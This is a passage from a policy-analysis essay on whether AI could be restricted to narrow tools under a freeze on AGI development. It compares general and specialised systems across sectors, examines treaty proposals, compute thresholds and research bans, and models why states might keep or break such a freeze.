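| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 points (2024) | Gemini Deep Think: 35 of 42 points (2025) |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 problems | o1-ioi: 213 of 600 points | o3: 396 of 600 points |
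| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4: 90.2% |

The gap in mathematics was larger than the scores suggest. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into the proof language Lean for Google DeepMind's specialised systems, which then took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, Gemini read the problems in English and solved five of the six within the contest's time limit, though Google had given this version extra mathematical training and hints. Aristotle, a specialised system from Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five that year, which means a general model wasn't necessary for a gold-medal result.

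The programming comparison comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training in programming and hand-built strategies for choosing which answers to submit, and the model competed under contest conditions in 2024. The later model o3 did much better on the same problems without those strategies. That fits Sutton's lesson, but o3 was also a stronger model to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising.

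In medicine, how useful narrow AI can be depends on the task. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori and colleagues (2023) got GPT-4 to outperform Google's medically trained Med-PaLM 2 by improving the prompts alone. In 2025 another Microsoft team tested AI on 304 difficult published cases, in which the system had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A general model coordinated by extra software diagnosed up to 85.5% correctly. Doctors, who weren't allowed to look anything up, averaged 20%.

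Narrow AI has better evidence from actual patients. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using a program that reads mammograms found 29% more cancers with a 44% lower reading workload (Hernström et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). In follow-up results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings, although the trial was designed only to show that the AI-supported method was no worse.

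General models have an advantage in forecasting world events because the questions can be about anything. Most specialised entrants are general models with added search tools. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-4.5 had an error score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. On the institute's trend line, AI would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026.

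It is still partly unsettled whether robotics needs general models. Larchenko and colleagues won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household chores, by adapting a general robot model to the tasks. This was the best available approach, but its score was too low for practical household use. It scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores.

### Where specialised systems still lead

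Weather forecasting remains a strong area for narrow AI. In February 2025 the European weather centre began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In protein structure prediction, the leading methods still build on AlphaFold. General models can run these specialized programs and interpret the results, but they haven't replaced the programs.

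Specialised systems also lead in driving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the robotaxi company Waymo, found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. But driving may need more general knowledge than it seems to. Aguirre notes that a small system can drive fairly reliably, but that very high reliability takes extensive understanding of the world. In December 2025 Waymo described a component trained using Gemini that helps its cars interpret rare situations. A strict ban on general models could stop Waymo from using it.

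In all three fields, the form of the data probably matters more than having an easily measured goal. Such a goal helps, since engineers can count crashes or compare a forecast with the next day's weather, but mathematics has clear goals too, and general models do very well there. Weather records, protein structures and driving logs are large, structured collections of measurements, and each system answers the same kind of question every time. General models learn mostly from text and images, which cover mathematics and programming much better than atmospheric pressure at 10 km.

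### Which sectors would lose most

Weather services and structural biology would lose little under a narrow-only rule, at least at first. Breast screening would probably keep most of its gains too. Fraud detection and industrial control should also do fairly well because, like these fields, they have plenty of records and repetitive questions. Self-driving cars could continue on familiar roads, but they might reach new cities more slowly and handle unusual events less well.

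Restricting AI to narrow tasks would harm medicine as a whole more than it would harm screening programmes. A doctor with a confusing patient doesn't know which specialised program to use, but a general model can consider the whole case. Drug researchers would keep models that predict how molecules bind but would lose help with combining evidence from different fields. The restriction would barely affect factory robots that repeat one movement, but it would severely limit home robots.

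Software would probably lose the most. Programmers already use general models heavily, their requests vary widely, and automated tests can often check the results without a physical experiment. Legal work, office administration, customer support and tutoring would also lose a lot, because they depend on language and on knowledge from many areas. Companies could still build a narrow tool for each common task, but they would struggle to cover the thousands of rare ones.

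Much of this loss would disappear if existing general models stayed legal, as MIRI's draft allows. A rule that also withdrew them would probably cause a larger loss than the 65% gap in Sytsma's typical result, because workers throughout his Tool World still have AI assistants.

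## Can permitted AI work be kept apart from work that leads to AGI?

Governments can keep useful AI while blocking AGI only if they can tell the two kinds of work apart. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, addressed a similar problem in an April 2000 essay for Wired about the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that small groups would soon be able to make things that copy themselves and spread out of control. Defensive shields wouldn't help, he thought, because developing them would be about as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

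Joy himself recognized the main difficulty, writing that verification gets harder in direct proportion to "the difficulty of distinguishing relinquished from legitimate activities". In 1945 nuclear technology divided fairly well into military and commercial uses, and inspectors could detect radioactivity. But companies were developing the newer technologies for sale, and the same work could serve military or commercial purposes.

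In *Promise + Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but thought his remedy was far too broad. He argued that nanotechnology came from many industries making things smaller for their own reasons, so no one could stop it by cancelling a single project. Medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so giving up broad fields would mean giving up most technical progress. He borrowed this argument from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had concluded that society should abandon modern technology altogether. Kurzweil also expected banned research to continue underground, among less responsible people.

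He did support "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Other critics thought it was hopeless even to try to choose which technologies to give up. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued that people can't judge inventions in advance because they can't even agree whether cars have been good for society. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a dystopia if anyone enforced it.

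Kurzweil's compromise works for nanotechnology because a tiny machine that can't copy itself is still useful, so engineers can leave out the dangerous part. It's much less clear that AI has a dangerous part that can be left out, because customers pay for general reasoning, which is also what a blocking regime is meant to limit. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, similarly contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where power stations and weapons are different things, whereas a more powerful AI is directly a more dangerous one.

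### How permitted work could help build AGI

Methods move easily from narrow AI to general AI. The transformer came from research on translation, the same job that Drexler used as his example of a bounded service. More recently, *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a training method called GRPO in a study of a small model specialised in mathematics. The model tries each problem several times, and training rewards the attempts that beat the group's average. This saves memory because no second model is needed to judge the attempts. In January 2025 DeepSeek announced that it had used GRPO to train R1, a general reasoning model close to the frontier.

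Narrow systems also depend on general ones. In February 2026 Waymo announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive worlds. This two-way exchange is the best-documented route, and it doesn't require anyone to break the rules, because researchers publish a method for one purpose and others use it for another.

The effect of coding assistants on the speed of AI research is harder to measure. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, even though they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up in February 2026 found that returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. Some programmers also avoided tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which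 probably hid part of the benefit.

More direct evidence comes from inside the AI companies. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models suggest changes to code and automated tests select the best ones. It sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The gain was small, but it shows that a coding tool can make a general model cheaper to train. The test by Kirgis and colleagues suggested that agents are still weaker at research judgement than at engineering.

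Even AI that helps only with engineering could speed up algorithmic progress. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and an assistant doubles coding speed. The researcher then finishes the same work in 80% of the time and can do 25% more work overall. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same proportion, the FLOP needed for a given ability would fall about fourfold a year instead of threefold (3^1.25 ≈ 3.95).

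The bigger problem under a ban is probably secret research. Scher and colleagues hope to enforce their research ban partly by keeping track of the few people who can do frontier work, but good AI assistants let a smaller secret team do the same work. Scher and colleagues also say it's much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't helping with banned research.

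Training small models on the outputs of large ones already takes little compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train an existing open model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unregistered. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, they performed only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 400 times below the level at which developers would need approval.

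Training on a large model's outputs can spread its abilities to other models even when its owner objects, but it doesn't create abilities that no model had before. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

There is less evidence that people could reach AGI by combining narrow systems. In a 2025 study, Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI merged the weights of a Japanese language model with those of models specialised in mathematics. The merged model solved about 52% of a set of school mathematics problems in Japanese, while none of the original models solved more than about 30%. However, all the original models descended from the same general language model, so this wasn't like joining AlphaFold to a chess program. People who combine very different programs usually have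 a general model choose which one to run. A regime that kept existing general models legal would therefore still let people combine narrow systems this way.

Turning a tool into an agent takes very little work. A language model can only produce text, but a program around it can treat some of that text as commands, run them and show the model the results. Mini-SWE-agent is one such program, about 100 lines long. In 2025 its developers reported that, with a strong model, it could fix about 65% of the software bugs in a standard test set. That percentage is uncertain because some of the problems are faulty and models may have seen others in training, but most of the ability was clearly in the model already. Regulators who enforced a ban on autonomous AI by examining only the model, without such a program, would therefore miss most of the problem.

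### What a FLOP limit can and can't separate

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for FLOP thresholds because the FLOP used in training tend to rise with ability, developers can estimate them before training, and outsiders can check them fairly cheaply. MIRI adds that a limit on ability itself would be better, but people learn what a model can do only after training it. Scaling laws don't solve this because they predict how errors on a text-prediction task fall as FLOP increase, with methods and data held fixed, but not when a model will be able to do AI research.

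Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. They don't think FLOP alone should decide what developers must do about a model. The draft treaty goes much further and makes any run above 10^24 FLOP illegal unless officials exempt it. A filter that picks out a harmless model only creates some paperwork for its developer, while a ban prevents anyone from getting the model. The argument for a filter therefore only partly supports the draft's cap.

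Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between FLOP and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, further training and techniques applied after training can all raise ability without much more computing. DeepSeek-R1 supports her argument, since it used about a fifth as many FLOP as GPT-4 but did far better on science and mathematics. Her criticism is strongest against a fixed threshold that regulators expect to last for years. It is weaker against a temporary precaution, which MIRI can defend even if the threshold is badly wrong, as long as it is too low rather than too high.

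Training FLOP is even less meaningful once inference is counted, because two models with the same training FLOP can perform very differently if one uses much more computing to answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP to answer each question on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. At the upper figure, one answer used as much computing as a training run that would require approval under the draft, and 100 answers used as much as the largest legal training run.

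Aguirre proposes separate caps on training, at 10^27 FLOP, and on inference speed, at 10^20 FLOP per second. The speed cap is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s working on one system, so only very large operators would reach it. Under the draft treaty, officials could instead limit the fast connections between chips, which training needs but inference mostly doesn't. The separation between training and inference may be weakening, because reinforcement learning spends much of its computing on inference to generate attempts before a smaller step changes the weights.

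Regulators also have to decide which computation counts toward a model's total. Suppose someone uses 10^22 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a model as large as GPT-4. Under the draft's definition of a training run, only the small model's 10^22 FLOP would seem to count. Aguirre would add the large model's 2 × 10^25, making the total about 2,000 times higher. His method closes the distillation loophole, but it is hard to apply strictly. Much of the text on the web now comes from large models, so almost any new model trained on web text would have to count some of their FLOP.

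This section compares the proposals using five systems that someone might want to train after a freeze starts: a driving system, a protein model, a theorem prover, a coding assistant and a general chatbot.

- Companies rarely publish the FLOP used to train driving systems, so it's unclear how a cap would affect them.
- Protein models fall on both sides of the line, with AlphaFold 2 near 10^22 FLOP and ESM3 slightly above 10^24.
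- So do theorem provers. DeepSeek released its Prover-V2 in two sizes in 2025. The large version started from the general model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The small one probably took somewhere around 10^23.
- A coding assistant would easily exceed the cap. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model with 32 billion weights, on about 5.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, without counting the general model it started from.
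- A new chatbot as good as the leading ones of 2026 would almost certainly be illegal.

Developers could still adapt an old model under the draft's 10^23 limit on post-training. For a model the size of Qwen2.5-Coder, the limit would allow about 500 billion tokens of extra training, a tenth of what Alibaba used. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, so this leaves a lot of room to improve coding assistants, and also to improve the abilities that the cap was supposed to limit.

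### Approved methods and exemptions

The draft adds a list of approved methods for every run above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI expects the list to allow methods that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would read the training code and treat any newer method as a sign of illegal research. This would stop developers from using better algorithms to get more ability from the same amount of computing, which a FLOP cap doesn't prevent.

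The list doesn't apply to small experiments, though, and new methods often come from them. The largest model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, which one H100 at full speed could do in about six and a half hours. Inspectors checking training runs would have found the transformer only when someone tried to use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP, and by then the researchers might have made the method public.

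The list would slow the use of new methods more than their discovery, including in fields that have little to do with AGI. It would not affect small driving and protein models, but a large protein model or theorem prover would have to use pre-treaty methods unless officials approved something newer.

Exemptions are meant to reduce this harm. Scher and colleagues name safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and would let the head of the technical body add other activities he or she thinks are safe. An exemption could permit training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

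The driving system is the easiest case because the draft names it. Protein models for drug research would probably qualify as medical technology. The theorem prover and the coding assistant would have to rely on the general clause, and the chatbot would presumably not be permitted.

Medical technology includes both narrow programs, such as those that read mammograms, and general language models adapted for medicine. An assistant that answers doctors' questions is usually the second kind. Google made Med-PaLM 2, for example, by adapting its general model PaLM 2. If officials let a company train such an assistant with 10^25 FLOP, the company would also have a strong general model. It could restrict what the public asked, but its own staff would still have the weights.

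Exempting only single-purpose medical programs would avoid this problem, but doctors would lose the kind of AI that helps them most with puzzling cases. A reasonable compromise would let medical developers adapt existing general models and exempt only large models that learn from biological measurements. That would probably allow Evo 2 but not a new medical chatbot. It wouldn't address separate dangers, such as a protein model that helps someone design a virus.

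### Banning research by what it improves

The draft's research ban is meant to separate work on specific applications from work that raises "general cognitive capabilities". Scher and colleagues list medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks as permitted. Better methods for training general-purpose AI would be restricted if they made it much more capable or much cheaper. Officials would decide whether to ban each kind of restricted work or let it continue under monitoring.

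Permitted work and work that leads to AGI overlap, however. *DeepSeekMath* would probably have looked like work on an application, because its model was small and trained for mathematics. GRPO, the training method the paper introduced, turned out to be useful for a general model, and regulators would have had to realise this before publication. Dertouzos's objection from 2000 applies better here than to cars.

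Whether work on each of the five systems stayed legal would depend on this judgement. Research on protein models would be mostly legal. Work on driving should be too, although better simulators may also help robots and general agents learn how the physical world works. Most work that made chatbots smarter would be illegal, but companies could still improve the interface.

Theorem proving is the hardest kind of AI work to keep separate. It is a specific application with clear scientific uses, and a computer can check the results. But a system that learns to break a hard problem into steps may also help with other kinds of reasoning. In DeepSeek's Prover-V2, the general model DeepSeek-V3 divided difficult theorems into smaller goals, and a smaller specialised prover then searched for their proofs. Officials could allow the small prover and ban work on the planning, but the planning was important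 to the system's improvement.

Coding research is nearly as difficult to separate. Training a model to fix larger programs teaches it to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, all of which a general agent also needs. It is also unclear whether the ban Scher and colleagues propose would cover improvements to the software around a model. They leave methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting, out of their definition of frontier methods, but elsewhere they say the research ban must cover better algorithms for inference. If the ban left this work out, people could keep making old models more autonomous, but if it were included, an ordinary company could need official advice before improving its customer-service software.

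The draft would put auditors inside some organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research, but the auditors would still make mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose officials review 1,000 projects a year, 10 of which would really advance AGI, and judge 95% of each kind correctly. On average, they would stop 9.5 dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones a year, and let one dangerous project through every two years. A stricter rule would catch more dangerous projects but also stop more harmless ones. When dangerous projects are rare, even a good reviewer can stop more harmless work than dangerous work.

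Scher and colleagues say their own definition of AI may be too broad because it could include spellcheckers. They keep it broad so that researchers can't escape the treaty by inventing a new kind of AI that it doesn't name.

### Aguirre's three-part test

Aguirre would regulate AI by whether it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can do long tasks or take important actions without much human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and learn new ones, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

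| Strong in | What the developer must do before training | What the developer must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly make a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Register with the national authority | Pass independent audits and show that the risk of major harm is low enough |
| All three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Guarantee a limit on the risk and include a shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove |
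| Any model above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Wait for an international agreement to lift the cap | The same |

Aguirre would also make developers of systems that are strong in all three strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. He expects most companies to avoid building such systems until they can prove them controllable. The test allows far more than the draft treaty. A new model the size of GPT-4 would be 20 times the draft's cap but a fiftieth of Aguirre's, and he classes GPT-4 as strong only in generality.

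He cites AlphaFold as an example of intelligence without generality or autonomy, so a protein model would face few requirements. He admits that this approach can go wrong, and says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and not autonomous. Self-driving cars are autonomous but not general. They might also count as intelligent, now that robotaxis have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and would then need audits. A theorem prover seems to be strong only in intelligence, unless it is an adapted general model that can still do other things.

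The test is most out of date for coding assistants. In March 2025 Aguirre listed "advanced coding assistants" among his examples of safe Tool AI. A strong one in 2026 can work on a long programming task without help, match experts on much of it, and answer questions about many other subjects, so it would probably count as strong in autonomy, intelligence and generality. A leading chatbot would too, because a short program can turn it into an agent and Aguirre's definition includes systems that people can easily make autonomous.

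The test partly succeeds here, since it puts the strictest rules on the systems that worry Aguirre most. But it also means many products people already use would need a guarantee that nobody knows how to give. If regulators ignored the words "can easily be made to", chatbots would need only registration and audits, and anyone could add autonomy afterwards. Aguirre notes that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others. He suggests training models that plan only a short way ahead, or that refuse to answer questions about what to do, though either limit would make them less useful.

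The test also requires judgements that people can't make reliably before training. A developer could ask for approval in time only if it knew that a new model would be strong in all three. Aguirre's caps limit the damage from wrong guesses, but at 10^27 FLOP they would allow models much larger than GPT-4.

### Where the proposals disagree

| New system | FLOP limits in the draft | Exemption in the draft | Research ban in the draft | Aguirre's test |
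|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Unclear, because companies rarely publish the FLOP | Yes, by name | Mostly permitted | Strong in one or two |
| Protein model | From free to illegal, depending on size | Probably, as medical technology | Permitted | Strong in one |
| Theorem prover | Monitored if small, illegal if large | Only under the general clause | Disputed | Strong in one, perhaps two |
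| Coding assistant | Illegal at current quality | Only under the general clause | Mostly restricted | Probably strong in all three |
| General chatbot | Illegal at current quality | No | Restricted | Strong in two or three |

All the proposals would allow some work on driving and protein models. They all treat new frontier chatbots as dangerous, though Aguirre would regulate them through safety requirements and the draft would ban their training. A government that only wanted to protect driving and protein models and stop new frontier chatbots could therefore use a fairly rough rule to separate them.

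Mistakes in regulating the theorem prover and the coding assistant would do more harm. Aguirre's plan for controlling AI depends on proving mathematically that people can shut a system down, and he expects AI to write many of those proofs. He also wants AI to help rewrite existing software so that it is provably secure. If regulators blocked strong theorem provers because they might lead to better general reasoning, they would also delay tools that could make AI safer. If they exempted provers of any size, a company could train a large general model and say it was for mathematics.

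One possible compromise is to exempt theorem provers trained only on formal proofs, not ordinary text. Such a system would be much harder to turn into a chatbot. It might also be a weaker prover, because the large version of Prover-V2 got much of its ability from a general model. Nobody has measured how much mathematics would be lost, so officials would have to guess.

The draft would keep existing coding assistants but stop improvements to them. Programmers would then keep most of the benefit they get now, and so would anyone doing secret AI research. Scher and colleagues note that AI companies already watch for users who want help with biological weapons, and operators could similarly watch for banned AI research. But they doubt that such monitoring is comprehensive, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers. The code for training a legal protein model also looks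 much like the code for training an illegal chatbot, so an assistant strict enough to refuse to help with the chatbot would often refuse biologists too.

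## Would the costs push states and firms to break the freeze?

Limits on AI work last only while governments want to keep them, however well officials draw the line between what is permitted and what is banned. Critics argue that a freeze undermines itself, because the more growth and science everyone gives up, the more a single country could gain by starting again while the others wait.

The argument that costs would push countries to break a freeze confuses what a country loses because everyone has stopped with what it could gain by restarting alone. A country that secretly trained a powerful model couldn't sell it or run its economy on it without revealing the violation, so it would recover little of the lost growth. It might still get a military advantage. The economic losses are therefore a stronger reason to leave openly, or to ask for exemptions, than to cheat.

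### When staying in pays

A government that cares only about its own country does better by staying in as long as:

gain from defecting < (chance of detection × penalty) + (added risk of catastrophe × the country's own loss in a catastrophe)

The added risk is how much the country's own defection raises the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that in year 1 defecting is worth half a year's GDP, roughly what Sytsma's model gives for reaching takeoff a year early. The other numbers here are invented. The country has an 80% chance of being caught, which would cost it half a year's GDP in sanctions. Defecting also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the country ten years' GDP.

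By year 10, unused ideas and cheaper chips have made a restart more valuable. Forbidden models also need fewer chips by then, so cheating is easier to hide.

| Percent of one year's GDP | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | 50 | 120 |
| Chance of detection × penalty | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Added risk × own loss | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Total cost of defecting | 90 | 70 |
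| Better choice | Stay | Defect |

If the gain from breaking the freeze grows at a steady rate and the chance of detection falls by a fixed amount each year, defecting becomes worthwhile in year 6. But that date depends heavily on how dangerous the government thinks superintelligence is.

| Added risk, as the government sees it | When defecting starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 0 points | Year 1 |
| 2 points | Year 3 |
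| 5 points | Year 6 |
| 25 points | Year 18 |

Governments that agreed on every other number could therefore leave the freeze 15 years apart. Trust also affects the decision to leave. If a government thinks its rival is already cheating, it will expect the catastrophe whether or not it stays in, so its own defection adds little risk. A false rumour of cheating could break a freeze that both sides wanted to keep.

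### Why the most valuable treaties are the hardest to keep

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties. Each country profits from its own pollution while all of them suffer from it, and no higher authority can force a country to sign. Barrett (1994) built two models of such treaties and found in both that the treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A simplified example shows why. Imagine 200 identical countries. When one cuts its pollution, every country, including itself, gains a benefit of 1. If cutting costs 2.5, two countries would lose by cooperating but three would gain. A treaty with three members is stable because if one left, the other two would stop cutting, and the leaver would lose more than it saved. With four members, any one could leave and still benefit from the other three's cuts, so the treaty doesn't grow beyond three. Its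 total gain is about 590, compared with 39,500 under full cooperation.

If the cost of cutting is 189.5 instead, cooperation is worthwhile only with at least 190 members. Nearly everyone then cooperates and the treaty produces 1,995 of a possible 2,100, but there is much less to gain.

FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* draws the same conclusion and cites the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which involved just four countries, as a success. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's prediction that agreements will be "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". MIRI's draft treaty would be both broad and deep, the combination that is hardest to sustain in Barrett's models.

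AI differs from pollution in two ways that could help a freeze hold. Only a few countries can build frontier AI now, although Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped alone, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. The bigger difference is that a country that breaks the freeze endangers itself. A country that keeps polluting while others cut back still gets cleaner air, but if one country built superintelligence after all the others gave it up, a catastrophe would also kill that country's own people.

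When every government believes this, each prefers to stay in the freeze as long as the others do. That is a coordination problem. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later Barrett paper, reports that states find coordination relatively easy but struggle to enforce cooperation against a member's own interest.

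Even one powerful sceptic would make the freeze depend on enforcement again, because a government that expects superintelligence to be safe sees an advantage in building it while others hold back. A successful freeze may also create sceptics, because years without a catastrophe can look like proof that there was never any danger.

### The race that a broken freeze would restart

Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's care. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much teams mind a rival winning. At 1, they think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

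If the teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of care can be as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the second team would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

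In the model, the danger also tends to increase as teams learn more about each other, which is a problem for a freeze that depends on inspection. MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China every declaration and inspection report. That would help them catch cheating, but if the treaty collapsed, they would start racing when they were probably angry and knew precisely how far along the other was. The model is very simple and isn't fitted to any data, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

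### How long can a pause hold?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The payoffs for each country are:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring changes this if it catches a cheat early enough for the other country to restart, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as when both countries keep the freeze.

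Monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly restarts at the beginning needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that restarts after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have less time to find the violation, and finding it faster costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

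| Change to Gan's example | Last month when cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader | Never holds |

These months aren't forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides some of them. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable even if the lead doesn't last, and in his example the original leader still reaches the strongest AI first after restarting. The table is more useful for showing which factors matter, and rivals of similar strength do worst. That's a problem for plans involving the United States and China, including the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause, which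 Gan wrote the paper partly to test.

MIRI's draft could last longer because it would stop the improvement of AI chips and might limit their production. The window in Gan's model shrinks because computing keeps growing, so without that growth it would stay open. A hardware freeze would therefore make the regime more stable, though it is probably the most expensive part for ordinary computing. But secret progress in algorithms would have a similar effect to extra chips, and officials would find it harder to measure.

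Fear of catastrophe doesn't always help sustain a pause in this model. When Gan used the AI Futures Project's much higher risk figures, a full-speed race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than race a cheating follower, so its threat to restart wasn't believable and monitoring couldn't deter cheating. The threat became believable after about six months of safety research, but cooperation could then hold only until month 10.4. A government this afraid of superintelligence would need a way to punish cheating other than building it.

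Agreements also differ in how far ahead a defector could get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on controls built into AI chips, compares agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race. It concludes that verification-based agreements are likely to be more stable because a defector could restart suddenly but would struggle to build a large lead.

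### Four ways to break a freeze

The draft treaty addresses secret cheating more thoroughly than any other violation. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, and a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. Inspectors could make up to 20 of these surprise visits a year in each country. But each visit would need the consent of every member of the executive council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and the regular inspectors' findings.

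Lost growth matters more for open withdrawal, since a country that leaves could use its new AI openly. Scher and colleagues propose rules meant to remove that benefit. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or destroy its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Members couldn't sell AI chips to it without special approval. If it then tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb them.

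These measures would probably keep most countries in. A country that imports its chips would lose access to existing AI by leaving, and it couldn't easily build anything better. The measures would work much less well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips, China is building its own supply chain, and other countries would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as letting each country permanently shut off the other's clusters or placing important hardware in third countries, but left these out of the draft.

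National security exemptions could break the freeze even if no one left it. The draft would allow less intrusive checks on sensitive sites, such as military data centres, so that governments would sign. This compromise is sensible, even though it could let a weapons laboratory hide a banned project. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom warns that a pause with a military exemption could move AI into less open organisations that focus more on destructive uses and may be worse at making it safe.

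Firms could also weaken the freeze legally, by seeking more of the draft's exemptions for activities that officials consider safe. Shareholders who had lost trillions of dollars would have a strong reason to lobby for these exemptions, and patients and scientists would often support them with better arguments. Detection and penalties would not deter this, because exemptions are legal. Each exemption may also add too little risk to seem worth refusing.

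Exemptions are probably the most likely way for costs to weaken a freeze. A sceptical government couldn't loosen the draft's limits alone, because the other could veto the change. But if both governments faced the same pressure from voters and companies, they could loosen the limits together and still call it a freeze.

### How a pause can go wrong even if nobody cheats

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he notes that a campaign could also do good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

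Several of his examples would make defection more likely. A pause could cause a recession and make people pessimistic about the future. They might then see the world as a zero-sum fight over limited resources, which would raise enmity in the race model. Work could also move to less cooperative countries, or the campaign itself could convince governments that AI was worth fighting over.

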